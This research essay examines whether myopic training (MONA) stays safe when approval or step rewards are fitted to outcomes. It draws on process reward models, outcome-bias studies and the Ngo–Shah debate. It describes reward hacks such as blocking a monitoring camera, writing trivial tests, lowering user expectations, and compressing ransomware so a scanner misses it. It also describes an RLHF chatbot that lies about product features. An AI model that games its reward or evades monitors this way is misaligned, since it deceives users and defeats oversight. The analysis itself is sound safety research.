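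This protection is hard to rely on because RL algorithms need agents to try different actions, and episodes from early in a round contain more random behavior than later ones. MONA agents sometimes tried the hack in the programming task, and refitting the approval model to such episodes would teach it about the hack. Developers may also deliberately collect more data from rare states, because the approval model is least accurate there.

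Language models can learn from this kind of loop. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Each round had three stages:

1. The agent played 10,000 episodes, including repeated attempts at the same task so that it would return to the same situations. For each action in each situation, Choudhury averaged the reward that followed.
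2. A second model learned to predict these averages.
3. The agent learned to give the response that this model scored highest at the current turn, while staying close to its previous policy.

Choudhury calls this policy iteration. The objective in the third stage has no term for later turns, so it has the same form as MONA with refitted approval. The agent's success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9 percent to 73.9, 85.8 and 88.1 percent over three successive rounds. Tasks could take up to 30 actions, yet most of the gain came in the first two rounds, far fewer than the worst case of one round per step. A policy that already succeeds in many episodes provides complete examples for the refit, as would a policy that sometimes completes a hack.

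In ALFWorld, the reward was task success, so a higher return was what the developer wanted. The experiment shows that refitted scores can teach an agent behavior that leads to reward many steps later, even if each update uses only the current turn. It does not show that a multi-step hack would reappear in the same way, because the experiment had no misspecified reward for such a hack to exploit.

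Poor fitting can also let the agent exploit the model's errors. In one run, after about 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall from 82 to 70 percent while its score from the learned model continued to rise. The agent had found responses that the model overrated. Choudhury attributes such failures to too little data for the model and to an agent that moves too far from the behavior in the data. An inaccurate approval model can thus delay a multi-step hack but allow single-step hacks of the model itself. Choudhury gathered new episodes and refitted the model, which improved performance again. In a system that uses MONA, each such refit would bring in more outcome information.

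### Learning a hack and planning for one

Refitting could lead an agent to block the camera for two different reasons. The approval model might learn from past episodes that blocking precedes high returns, and the agent might then choose blocking because the model approves of it. Or the agent might block the camera in one round to produce data that will make the next approval model rate blocking more highly.

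Myopic training removes the incentive to shape future approval. An action in the first round earns the score that the first approval model gives it, and the second model cannot change that score later. If developers updated the approval model mid-episode, ordinary RL could reward an agent for influencing the update, because the agent would collect the higher scores later in the same episode. By the reasoning behind Theorem 3.1, myopic training would not reward this. Selection between whole training runs could still favor agents that influence their future training, but the updates themselves do not encourage it.

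Nothing comparable stops the approval model from learning to reward the first step of a hack. Here the outcome information reaches the approval model through the developers' data and fitting procedure, which are outside the agent's optimization. As in the frozen-model experiment, the agent does not need to plan ahead.

Developers would therefore do better to compare successive approval models than to look for signs of scheming in the agent's reasoning, which would miss the problem. They could find the actions whose scores have risen most and ask the overseer why those actions deserve more approval. In the two-step example, the score for blocking rises from 0 to 1.5 at the first full refit, while the score for the honest move stays at 1. If the overseer can justify that rise only by pointing to the returns, results have replaced the overseer's judgment in that score.

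### What Heath tested

Heath, an independent researcher, published the closest experiment in March 2026. He packaged the public Camera Dropbox code for easier use and replaced the exact approval with several alternatives, including noisy, deliberately wrong and learned versions.

His figures for ordinary RL and for MONA with exact approval come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and only the learned-approval results come from new training runs. The table compares these figures with his best run using learned approval. For that run, the figure in the last row is the remainder after the other two rows.

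| Behavior | Ordinary RL | MONA with exact approval | MONA with learned approval, best run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward hack | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behavior | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Neither | 0.7% | 0.1% | 88.1% |

Heath used the difference between the outputs of two simple classifiers as the learned approval. Given the time, state and action, one classifier estimated the probability of intended behavior and the other the probability of hacking. In the best run, he trained the classifiers on a dataset of size 512 and adjusted their outputs to make the probabilities more accurate.

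The absence of hacking in this run is weak evidence of safety, because the agent had hardly learned anything. Its average true return was −0.363, while an agent that wanders for all 50 steps without pushing in a box gets −0.5. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. He also asks whether MONA constrained the agent or the approval was too weak to train a coherent policy.

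The runs were also very short, lasting 768 to 3,072 PPO steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. If each step is one move on the board, the best run, with 1,536 steps, had time for only about 31 full-length episodes. An agent is unlikely to learn in so few attempts to block the camera, push in one box and then push in the other. Most configurations also used a single random seed, so the results show little about how much performance varies between runs.

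More training would help with these problems but would not answer the question about refitting. Heath's classifiers learned from labels that already distinguished hacking from intended behavior, and approval went down when they predicted a hack. A developer who refits approval to measured returns has no such labels, and the data make a hack look twice as good as the intended behavior.

The comparison suggests that outcome information is not always harmful. Heath's classifiers learned from what happened in past episodes, as a refitted approval model would, but their labels recorded whether the agent had done what the designers wanted. The measured return records only how many boxes went in and how long it took.

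### An experiment that would settle the question

The public code already includes most of what a direct test needs. Researchers could train a MONA agent with exact approval for about a million steps, save its episodes (including the exploratory ones), fit a new approval model to the measured return after each action, and train again. They could repeat this for ten or more rounds with at least ten random seeds. Only the source of the approval should differ between conditions:

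| Approval after the first round | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| The same exact approval in every round | Hacking stays near zero |
| A full refit to measured returns | Hacking rises toward the rate under ordinary RL |
| A mixture of returns and the original judgment | Hacking returns above some weight on results, and that weight falls as the agent gets better at pushing in the second box |
| A full refit to ideal returns | Hacking stays near zero |

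The condition with ideal returns would show whether the harm comes from refitting itself or from refitting to a flawed measure. In each round, the researchers should record how often the camera is blocked in the data and how the approval model scores blocking it compared with the honest move. If hacking did not return, these records would show whether the agent never tried it, the approval model fitted it badly, or the derivation left something out.

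A further test could check whether agents try to shape their future approval. The researchers would mark some episodes visibly to the agent, use only the data from those episodes in the next refit, and discard the rest. A myopically trained agent should block the camera equally often in marked and unmarked episodes. If it blocked the camera more often in marked episodes, it would be responding to an incentive that myopic training is supposed to remove.

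Nobody appears to have published this experiment as of December 2026. Heath's proposals for further work include longer runs and approval from simulated outcomes, but not repeated refitting. The convergence proof already guarantees that the hack returns when the calculation is exact and the data are complete. So the main thing left to measure is how many rounds it takes when the agent rarely blocks the camera and the approval model must generalize from a few examples.

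## Step-by-step reward models labeled from final answers

Nobody has published a test of repeated refitting with MONA, but developers of language models already derive scores for single steps from final results, mostly in mathematics and programming. There, a model writes out its solution in steps and a process reward model (PRM) scores each one. A PRM fills the same role as an approval model, and whether its scores exclude outcomes depends on the source of its training labels. At first people judged the steps to produce these labels, but developers increasingly produced them by checking the final answer.

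### From human labels to sampled completions

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained an early PRM on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. People marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained an error or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. The annotators saw the whole attempt and a reference solution, so even these labels involved some hindsight. During training, the model proposed 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest PRM score and moved on to the next step. Each step was its own episode, so this was a form of myopic optimization.

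*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) scaled the approach up to 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions. Collecting the labels cost so much that the researchers could not test their design choices at full scale.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without the labelers by defining a good step as one that can lead to the correct answer. Their procedure needs only problems with known answers:

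1. A model writes a solution in steps.
2. A second model, the completer, receives the solution up to a given step and finishes it N times.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one.
4. The step gets a hard label of 1 if at least one completion is correct, and 0 otherwise. Alternatively, it gets a soft label, the fraction of completions that are correct.
5. After labeling every step this way, the developers train a PRM to predict the labels.

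Suppose a shop sells three boxes of 12 pencils and five loose pencils, and the question is how many it sells in total. The answer is 41. With eight completions for each possible first step, the results might be:

| First step | Correct completions | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Three boxes hold 3 × 12 = 36 pencils" | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| "Three boxes hold 3 + 12 = 15 pencils" | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
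| "Each box holds 12 + 5 = 17 pencils" | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The second step is wrong, but one completion corrected the error by starting over, so the hard label is 1. If each of N completions succeeds with probability p, a step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a bad step with p = 0.1, this is 34 percent with four completions, 57 percent with eight and over 99 percent with 64. Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they labeled 160 steps by hand. The hard labels were 86 percent accurate with four completions and less accurate with more. They used hard labels anyway because these were easier to implement and produced about equally good reward models.

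The soft label shows most clearly what the procedure measures. Let μ be the completer's policy, and let the reward be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For step a in state s, the label's expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{soft label}]=P_{\mu}(\text{correct final answer}\mid s,a)=Q^{\mu}(s,a),$$

which is the action value from the Camera Dropbox calculation, with the completer in the agent's place. The label therefore estimates the chance of success if the completer takes over, whether or not the step is valid. In the main *Math-Shepherd* experiments, the completer was a fixed 7-billion-parameter model, much like the frozen model that made loan decisions. If developers instead use the latest version of the agent as the completer, the label estimates the agent's own current chance of success, and repeated relabeling becomes policy iteration.

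The labels worked well for training. The table shows how often Mistral-7B, a small open model, solved problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before RL | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| RL with a reward model for whole solutions | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| RL with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM | 84.1% | 33.0% |

On MATH, a PRM trained on the automatic labels was also better at picking correct solutions than one trained on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. This doesn't show that the automatic labels were more accurate, because there were four times as many of them and they were for solutions written by the kind of model under test, while the human labels were for solutions written by GPT-4. Wang, Li and colleagues say that their labels cost significantly less than human annotation but give no figure, and they list the computing needed for completions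 as a limitation.

### Reward models that learn during RL

A later method made the completions unnecessary. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a reward model on whole responses but writes the reward in a form that splits into parts:

$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

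Here y is a response, y_t is its t-th token (a word or part of a word), and y_{<t} is everything before that token. The reward model π_φ is itself a language model, π_ref is the reference model it is compared with, and β is a scaling constant. The probability a language model gives a response is the product of the probabilities it gives the tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token.

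Training targets only the total, raising it for correct responses and lowering it for incorrect ones. Each term then serves as its token's score, although no individual token was labeled. With β = 0.05, if π_φ gives a token twice the probability that π_ref does, the token scores 0.05 × ln 2 ≈ 0.035. This method beat a baseline modeled on *Math-Shepherd* while using less than 1/38 of the baseline's training data.

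Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used these scores in a method called PRIME, which updates the reward model throughout RL. In each iteration, the agent writes four responses to each of 256 problems, and a program grades them. The reward model scores every token and then learns from the grades by minimizing

$$-\big[r_o\log\sigma(r_\phi(y))+(1-r_o)\log(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y)))\big],$$

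where r_o is the grade from 0 to 1, and σ is a function that converts the reward into a number between 0 and 1. This loss is smallest when that number equals the grade. The agent then learns from the token scores and the grades together. Approval-style scores and outcomes thus meet again after every batch, so a round takes minutes of training instead of a whole run.

The starting model averaged 28.8 percent on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. After 240 steps of RL, it reached 36.9 percent with outcome rewards alone and 41.0 percent with PRIME. When Cui and colleagues froze a separately trained PRM instead of updating it, the PRM became steadily worse at telling correct responses from incorrect ones, because the agent's responses became less like the data the PRM was trained on.

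Cui and colleagues therefore recommend updating the reward model from outcomes to protect against reward hacking. This seems to contradict the case for MONA, but they mean hacks that exploit errors in the reward model, as in Choudhury's experiment. Updating on new outcomes corrects those errors, but it can't remove a hack that scores well on the measured outcome, and it would raise the scores for the steps that lead to one.

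PRIME credits each token with the scores of later tokens and with the final grade, so it is not myopic. It shows how easily outcomes enter step scores, but doesn't test whether they would undo MONA.

In another design, *RL Tango* (2025), the verifier is a language model that judges each step in writing and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It is rewarded for a correct verdict and a well-formed response, but not for accurate step judgments. The solver learns from those judgments as well as from its own final answers. It averaged 46.1 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0 percent for a model that learned from final answers alone. In a separate test with known step labels, the verifier's step judgments improved along with its verdicts.

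Joint training also created new ways to fail. At first, most solutions were wrong, so the Tango verifier learned to reject everything until the researchers gave the rare correct solutions more weight. They also reduced the weight on step judgments from 0.1 to 0.001 over the course of training to limit reward hacking. *$V_1$* (2026) describes a loop in which a solver may start writing empty answers because they are easy for its verifier to judge. Despite these problems, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again rewards a verifier only for predicting the outcome, then uses its step judgments as labels.

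### A model that grades its own steps in hindsight

Self-distillation removes the separate reward model. In the version by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the model answers a question and then receives feedback, such as an error message, a failed test or a correct solution from another attempt. With this feedback in view, the same model goes back over its original answer and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token. The credit for a possible token ŷ at position t is

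$$A_t(\hat y)=\log\frac{\pi(\hat y\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(\hat y\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where x is the question and f the feedback. The credit is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

In one example, the model had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Its answer included n, and the feedback was to exclude it. On the second pass, the model's probabilities changed mainly at the point where it had made the mistake. If the probability of the original token fell there from 0.6 to 0.15 and that of a better token rose from 0.1 to 0.5, their credits would be ln(0.15/0.6) ≈ −1.39 and ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 1.61. Training would then make the model more likely to produce the better token even when it gets no feedback.

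An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 48.8 percent of the problems in LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming tasks, compared with 41.2 percent after standard RL from outcomes. It also matched the final accuracy of standard RL while generating a quarter as many answers. Science and tool-use tasks gave only a score as feedback, so the researchers showed the model one of its own successful attempts. It averaged 70.2 percent on these tasks, compared with 66.6 percent for standard RL.

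This update looks a lot like MONA. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) points out that the update leaves out the term that would credit a token with its effect on later tokens. The paper treats this as a defect and constructs a two-step problem in which the update never finds the best policy. MONA relies on the same omission for safety, but here the scorer has seen the result, so an early step can get credit immediately if it led to success in a way the model can recognize afterward.

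### Why MONA excludes these labels

Farquhar and colleagues cite *Math-Shepherd* among the methods that break their rule against observing an action's consequences. Their concern applies even though the method uses only what a completer did next, not what the agent itself did. In the loan experiment, approval also came from another model's continuation, and the agent still learned to slant its summaries.

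A label based on completions credits a step because it works, even if nobody can explain why. In mathematics, this helps because a PRM can learn to value an approach that human labelers would have marked down. In a task with a flawed reward, the label also credits the first step of a hack, even if a human overseer would have had no particular reason to score that step above an honest one.

### When the final answer is a reliable check

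Excluding outcomes has a downside and, in some tasks, little benefit. No step in a model's solution can change the correct answer to a word problem. Uesato and colleagues also expect incorrect steps in mathematics to make a correct answer less likely, so a label based on the answer is a reasonable guide to the quality of the reasoning.

Their results support this. Besides the PRM, they trained a reward model on steps labeled by whether the final answer was correct. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time but with its own training labels only 77 percent. They suspect that recognizing a valid step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used this reward model for RL instead of rewarding correct answers directly, the share of correctly answered problems with a mistake in the reasoning fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. That share was 3.8 percent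 for their best model trained with human step labels and 3.4 percent for their best model trained with outcome labels. These rates are rough because the annotators often disagreed, but they give no sign that human labels were safer for this task.

Cui and colleagues go further and adopt the term "unhackable rewards" for exact matching against a known answer. This is too strong, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. One solution in Uesato and colleagues' study contained the statement "there are 2 days in a day" but still gave the correct number of face masks.

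Checks more complicated than exact matching also make mistakes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared several programs and models that grade mathematics answers during RL. With one trained grader, the reward began to diverge from GPT-4o's judgments after about 450 iterations, and training eventually collapsed. Rewards from the other graders stayed close to GPT-4o's judgments. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, in which 28.5 percent of the tasks accepted an incorrect fix. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a language-model experiment in which the reward from a faulty checker rose while correctness fell.

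Developers can at least look for such faults before training, because the faults don't depend on what the agent does. In some fields, they can also label steps without using outcomes or paying people to do it. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose on step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. These labels depend on whether each step is valid, not on whether it later led to success.

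### When the agent can influence the check

Few agent tasks have anything like a proof checker, so it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), developers then have to estimate this from eventual outcomes. *AgentRM* (2025) does so by training a reward model on 16 complete attempts at each task and scoring each action by how much it changes the predicted result. Sampling completions is harder because developers must be able to restart the task from the middle. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that this is impractical for robots. It is equally impractical for an agent that has sent an email, unless developers build a simulator.

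The programming task from the MONA experiments shows what can go wrong when an agent's early actions affect the final check. Suppose developers apply the *Math-Shepherd* procedure to its first step, in which the agent writes tests. A completer then writes the code eight times for each set of tests, with these invented results:

| Tests the agent wrote | Programs that pass the agent's tests | Programs that pass separate, hidden tests |
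|---|---:|---:|
| Thorough | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Trivial | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Trivial tests get a soft label of 1 if the label depends on the agent's own tests, but 0.25 if it depends on the hidden tests. Thorough tests get 0.625 either way. The completer, the labeling procedure and the myopic update are the same in both cases, so the hack of writing trivial tests gets the higher label only when the agent has written the tests that decide whether it succeeded.

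Hidden tests solve the problem here because someone can write them without the agent's help. Such independent tests are much harder to write when success depends on a person's reaction. Uesato and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an assistant trained for overall user satisfaction that learns to steer users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. They suggest judging each action separately, so that later changes in the user's preferences don't affect its reward. This protection disappears if developers fit the separate judgments to satisfaction ratings, because remarks that lower the user's expectations tend to come before good ratings. The reward model then learns to score such remarks highly, and a myopic agent learns to make them.

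Developers have begun to score individual turns of conversation with related methods. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) tests turn-level rewards on mathematics tutoring, medical recommendations and document writing. In tutoring, whether a reward reflects approval or outcomes could depend simply on when and how someone measures success. A tutor can raise the rating a student gives at the end of a lesson by making the lesson feel easy. It is much harder for the tutor to influence an exam that someone else writes and grades a week later, though it can still teach to the test if it knows the format.

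## Reviewers who know how the case ended

Developers who don't want to compute labels from results can pay people to judge each action instead. These people's ratings can still carry outcome information into the approval signal if they learn how an episode ended before they rate its steps. A judge gives a foresight rating before learning an action's outcome and a hindsight rating afterward. Doctors who review a colleague's care often have to give hindsight ratings, because the review usually happens only after something has gone wrong.

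### The same care with a different injury

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which anesthesia had gone wrong. The injury was temporary in some cases and permanent in others, and the researchers wrote a second version of each case that changed only the severity to its opposite. They divided all the versions at random into two sets and gave them to the reviewers, who did not know the purpose of the study. The reviewers rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice.

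In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was worse. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. The reviewers were experts judging their own specialty, and they could have rated a case impossible to judge.

A reviewer might reasonably infer from a permanent injury that the care was worse than the record suggests, so the shift is not necessarily a mistake. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, had already tried to rule out this explanation by telling participants everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, including the odds. In one case, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a man with heart disease. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy,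 but 8 percent of patients die from it. Twenty students rated such decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating of the decision to operate was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died.

The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four showed the bias.

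In another of their experiments, outcomes led people to prefer the worse decision-maker. Participants read about a student who drew cards for both of them, with each red card winning them $20 apiece. The student drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colors, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching was a mistake if the first card was red, because that was evidence that the unknown deck had more red cards, and it was right if the first card was black. When both cards won, switching had been a mistake, yet 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again and only 1 became less willing. When both cards lost, switching had been right, but 3 became more willing and 12 less.

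A much larger replication confirmed the basic effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average when the patient survived and 0.68 when he died. Most thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it probably or definitely should not, and they still rated the decision 1.71 on average after a success and 0.96 after a failure. No group rated the decision without being told an ending, so the study can't show how much of the gap came from rewarding success and how much from punishing failure.

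### Whether warnings help

Participants who already believed that outcomes shouldn't count were biased anyway, so a reminder of the principle is unlikely to be enough. This problem matters to courts because jurors often know about the harm before they judge whether someone was careless. Clarkson and colleagues (2002), in *Debiasing the Outcome Effect*, studied instructions for jurors in lawsuits against auditors who had failed to detect a fraud. They described earlier attempts to find effective ways to reduce the bias as "largely unsuccessful", and Conklin (2022) repeats that verdict in *Mitigating Hindsight Bias*.

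Instructions to ignore outcomes may fail partly because people disagree with them. *Intentionally Biased* (Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) argues that people often deliberately use information they "should" ignore. This fits the replication, in which most participants defended using outcomes. Developers who want raters to disregard results might therefore have to convince them that doing so makes sense.

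Some prompts seem to reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues, in which people showed less of this bias after the researchers drew their attention to the decision-maker's intentions. Seeing both endings may also help. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, each student rated both versions of every case. Students gave the two versions equal ratings 46 percent of the time, often because they remembered their earlier answer. Neither approach removes the bias completely, which is why AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, recommends hiding the outcome from people who classify diagnostic mistakes.

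All these studies used human judges, who mostly assessed medical decisions. They don't show how strongly an AI overseer would react to an outcome, or whether raters who judge hundreds of routine computer actions would react as strongly as doctors reading about a permanent injury.

### Ngo and Shah on waiting for the result

In 2020, five years before the MONA paper, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, later the paper's senior author, debated whether overseers of a myopically trained agent should wait for results. Ngo's example was an agent that sends an email. Under myopic training, the overseer has to decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea. In ordinary RL, the overseer can wait until a reply shows how good the email was before giving a high or low reward, and the algorithm then credits that reward to the email. Ngo considered losing this option a serious handicap,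 because recognizing a good result is much easier than predicting one.

Shah replied that myopic training doesn't require the overseer to judge immediately. Developers could let the agent finish, show the overseer the whole trajectory (the actions and their results), and then collect approval for each action separately. This would require little technical change, since most deep RL algorithms already wait until the end of an episode before they use the rewards.

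Ngo objected that this would bring back the incentive that myopic training was meant to remove. If a series of actions manipulates the overseer into thinking that the final state is wonderful, an overseer who looks back from that state will give higher approval to every action that led to it, and training will reinforce them all. The overseer has then done the credit assignment that the algorithm would otherwise have done. Ngo called this "semi-myopia", because the algorithm is still myopic but the evaluations depend on actual consequences. He thought it was worth exploring because it would make agents more competitive, but he also thought it would increase the risk of manipulation.

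The research on outcome bias supports Ngo's premise that people who know the ending will judge the earlier steps by it. Let f(s, a) be the foresight rating for action a in situation s, and suppose that a good-looking ending raises the rating by δ. If the agent follows policy π after the action, the average hindsight rating is

$$\mathbb{E}[r^{A}(s,a)]=f(s,a)+\delta\,P_{\pi}(\text{good-looking ending}\mid s,a).$$

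The last term is the action value that ordinary RL would compute if the reward for a good-looking ending were δ. Outcome bias therefore works like the weight on results in the Camera Dropbox example, except that it takes effect in the first round, before anyone refits an approval model.

Suppose, for example, that an agent handles refunds, which usually take a week. It can tell a customer this, or it can warn that refunds may take up to three months. In a second email a week later, it announces that the money has arrived, and a customer who expected a long wait is more likely to send an enthusiastic thank-you note. With invented numbers and δ = 0.3, the ratings for the first email are:

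| First email | Foresight rating | Chance of a thank-you note | Average hindsight rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "About a week" | 0.70 | 40% | 0.82 |
| "Up to three months" | 0.60 | 90% | 0.87 |

A foresight rater slightly prefers the honest estimate, but a hindsight rater prefers the gloomy one whenever δ is greater than 0.2. Above that threshold, myopic training on hindsight ratings teaches the agent to lower expectations. A δ of 0.3 would match the shift that Caplan and colleagues found, although a permanent injury probably influences reviewers more than a thank-you note does.

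Hindsight can also help the overseer. After reading the whole exchange, the overseer can see that the refund took only a week and mark the first email down for its needless warning. This is the benefit of Shah's proposal. Whether it outweighs the bias depends on how carefully the overseer looks for such problems when the customer is happy.

Shah accepted part of the objection. He wrote that developers who worry about manipulation that takes a certain number of actions should evaluate the trajectory before it runs that long. Ngo answered that this would not be enough, because a competent overseer has to predict what comes next. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the overseer has to predict the following ones in detail, and the predicted propaganda may then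 influence the overseer. Ngo doubted that an overseer could predict well enough to approve good engineering plans without also being able to recreate persuasive text.

Ngo and Shah disagreed mainly about how people judge actions. Ngo thought that overseers of a competitive agent would have to estimate how good its results would be, in which case they might as well look at the results. Shah thought that people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb, and that an overseer more capable than the agent could judge its actions in other ways. He also argued that small errors in approval are much less likely to encourage catastrophic behavior than small errors in a reward for outcomes. Outcome bias weakens this last argument when ratings are given in hindsight, because a single misleading result can change the ratings of many steps in the same direction.

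### When hindsight makes answers more honest

Foresight ratings can also teach an agent bad behavior, and hindsight ratings have corrected this in experiments. Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows raters a simulated consequence of the answer before they rate it.

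In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see a table with eight features of each product, but the customer can't. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution, for instance, has to ask which ones have it. A larger language model plays the customer, decides what to buy, if anything, and compares the service with that of another chatbot. In the RLHF condition, it makes this comparison right after deciding. In the hindsight condition, it first learns whether the product meets its requirement.

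The researchers also calculated the customer's true utility, which was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. After RLHF, a small Llama-2 model had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was −0.71. When the model was trained with hindsight, the rating was 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. In one example, the RLHF model falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the hindsight model correctly answered that none did.

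They then tested similarly trained Llama-3 models on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the item.

| Average result | RLHF model | Hindsight model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
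| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two models seemed about equally good at first, so immediate ratings alone would not have revealed the problem.

Liang and colleagues explain the result by comparing what each kind of rating estimates:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B_z}\big[EU(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim W}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

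Here s is the state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K resolution, z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and EU is the expected utility of what the customer does next. The first formula averages over the customer's beliefs, B_z, so a false claim about the televisions can raise the rating. The second averages over the predictions of a separate world model, W, which the conversation can't change. A false claim can still lead the customer to buy the wrong television, but under the second formula this lowers the rating.

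The world model doesn't have to be very accurate. True utility was still 0.12 when the researchers used the chatbot's own small model to simulate the consequences. Training with hindsight also improved the model's honesty on other tasks. Its average score on a benchmark for made-up information was 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after RLHF.

These results are a serious challenge to MONA, because immediate ratings from a poorly informed judge made the chatbot harmful. But the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of hindsight from the benefit of knowing the facts. A rater who could see the product table would also have caught the false claim about 8K resolution, without learning what the customer bought.

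The shopping chatbot's score, like the loan agent's in the frozen-model experiment, depended on a decision that another model made from its text. The loan agent learned to slant its summaries because its score rewarded decisions that followed nationality. The chatbot's score depended on whether the customer got a suitable product, and the chatbot couldn't change a television's resolution. The outcome was safe to use, as it was with the word problems, because the chatbot couldn't influence the standard for success.

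### MONA's reply

Farquhar and colleagues respond that hindsight feedback addresses sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which is a single-step hack, but risks encouraging multi-step hacks. They cite their frozen-model result as an example. For future superhuman systems, they think it would be safer to keep foresight ratings and deal with single-step hacks through scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people judge work they couldn't evaluate alone.

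In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that is supposed to earn money with a computer discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A scanner would normally catch the malicious code, but ordinary RL could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing a file doesn't look more useful to an overseer than leaving it uncompressed. But if the overseer rates each action after seeing the day's earnings and a clean scanner report, compression gets a higher rating because it came before a good result, even if the overseer never finds out what was in the file.

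The reply is a judgment about which danger will matter more, and nobody has compared the two kinds of rating on a task that allows both hacks. The evidence for hindsight comes from short conversations with facts that a rater can check, while the evidence against it comes from a loan task whose data the researchers designed to reward discrimination. Hindsight seems the better choice for a shopping assistant today, but an agent that works for days and can influence its own success metrics is much closer to the case that worries Farquhar and colleagues.

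### How much an overseer can safely see

The two approaches give opposite advice about how long to wait. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees N steps of consequences, the comparison between two courses of action differs from their true difference in utility by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ is the discount factor and the bracket is the range of possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and a range of 1, this limit falls from 9 at N = 0 to about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, so longer is better. But the proof assumes that raters recognize good and bad consequences correctly when they see them. If the agent can make a bad consequence look good, every extra step gives it more opportunity to do so.

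Shah's 2025 advice to show overseers the immediate consequence of each action is a compromise. The overseer also sees the history of the task. If the overseer approved a wrong click, the agent should go back next, and the overseer can approve that too. Shah expects such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. He also suggests grouping perhaps 100 small operations, such as clicks, into one action, so the overseer would see a much later consequence than that of a single click.

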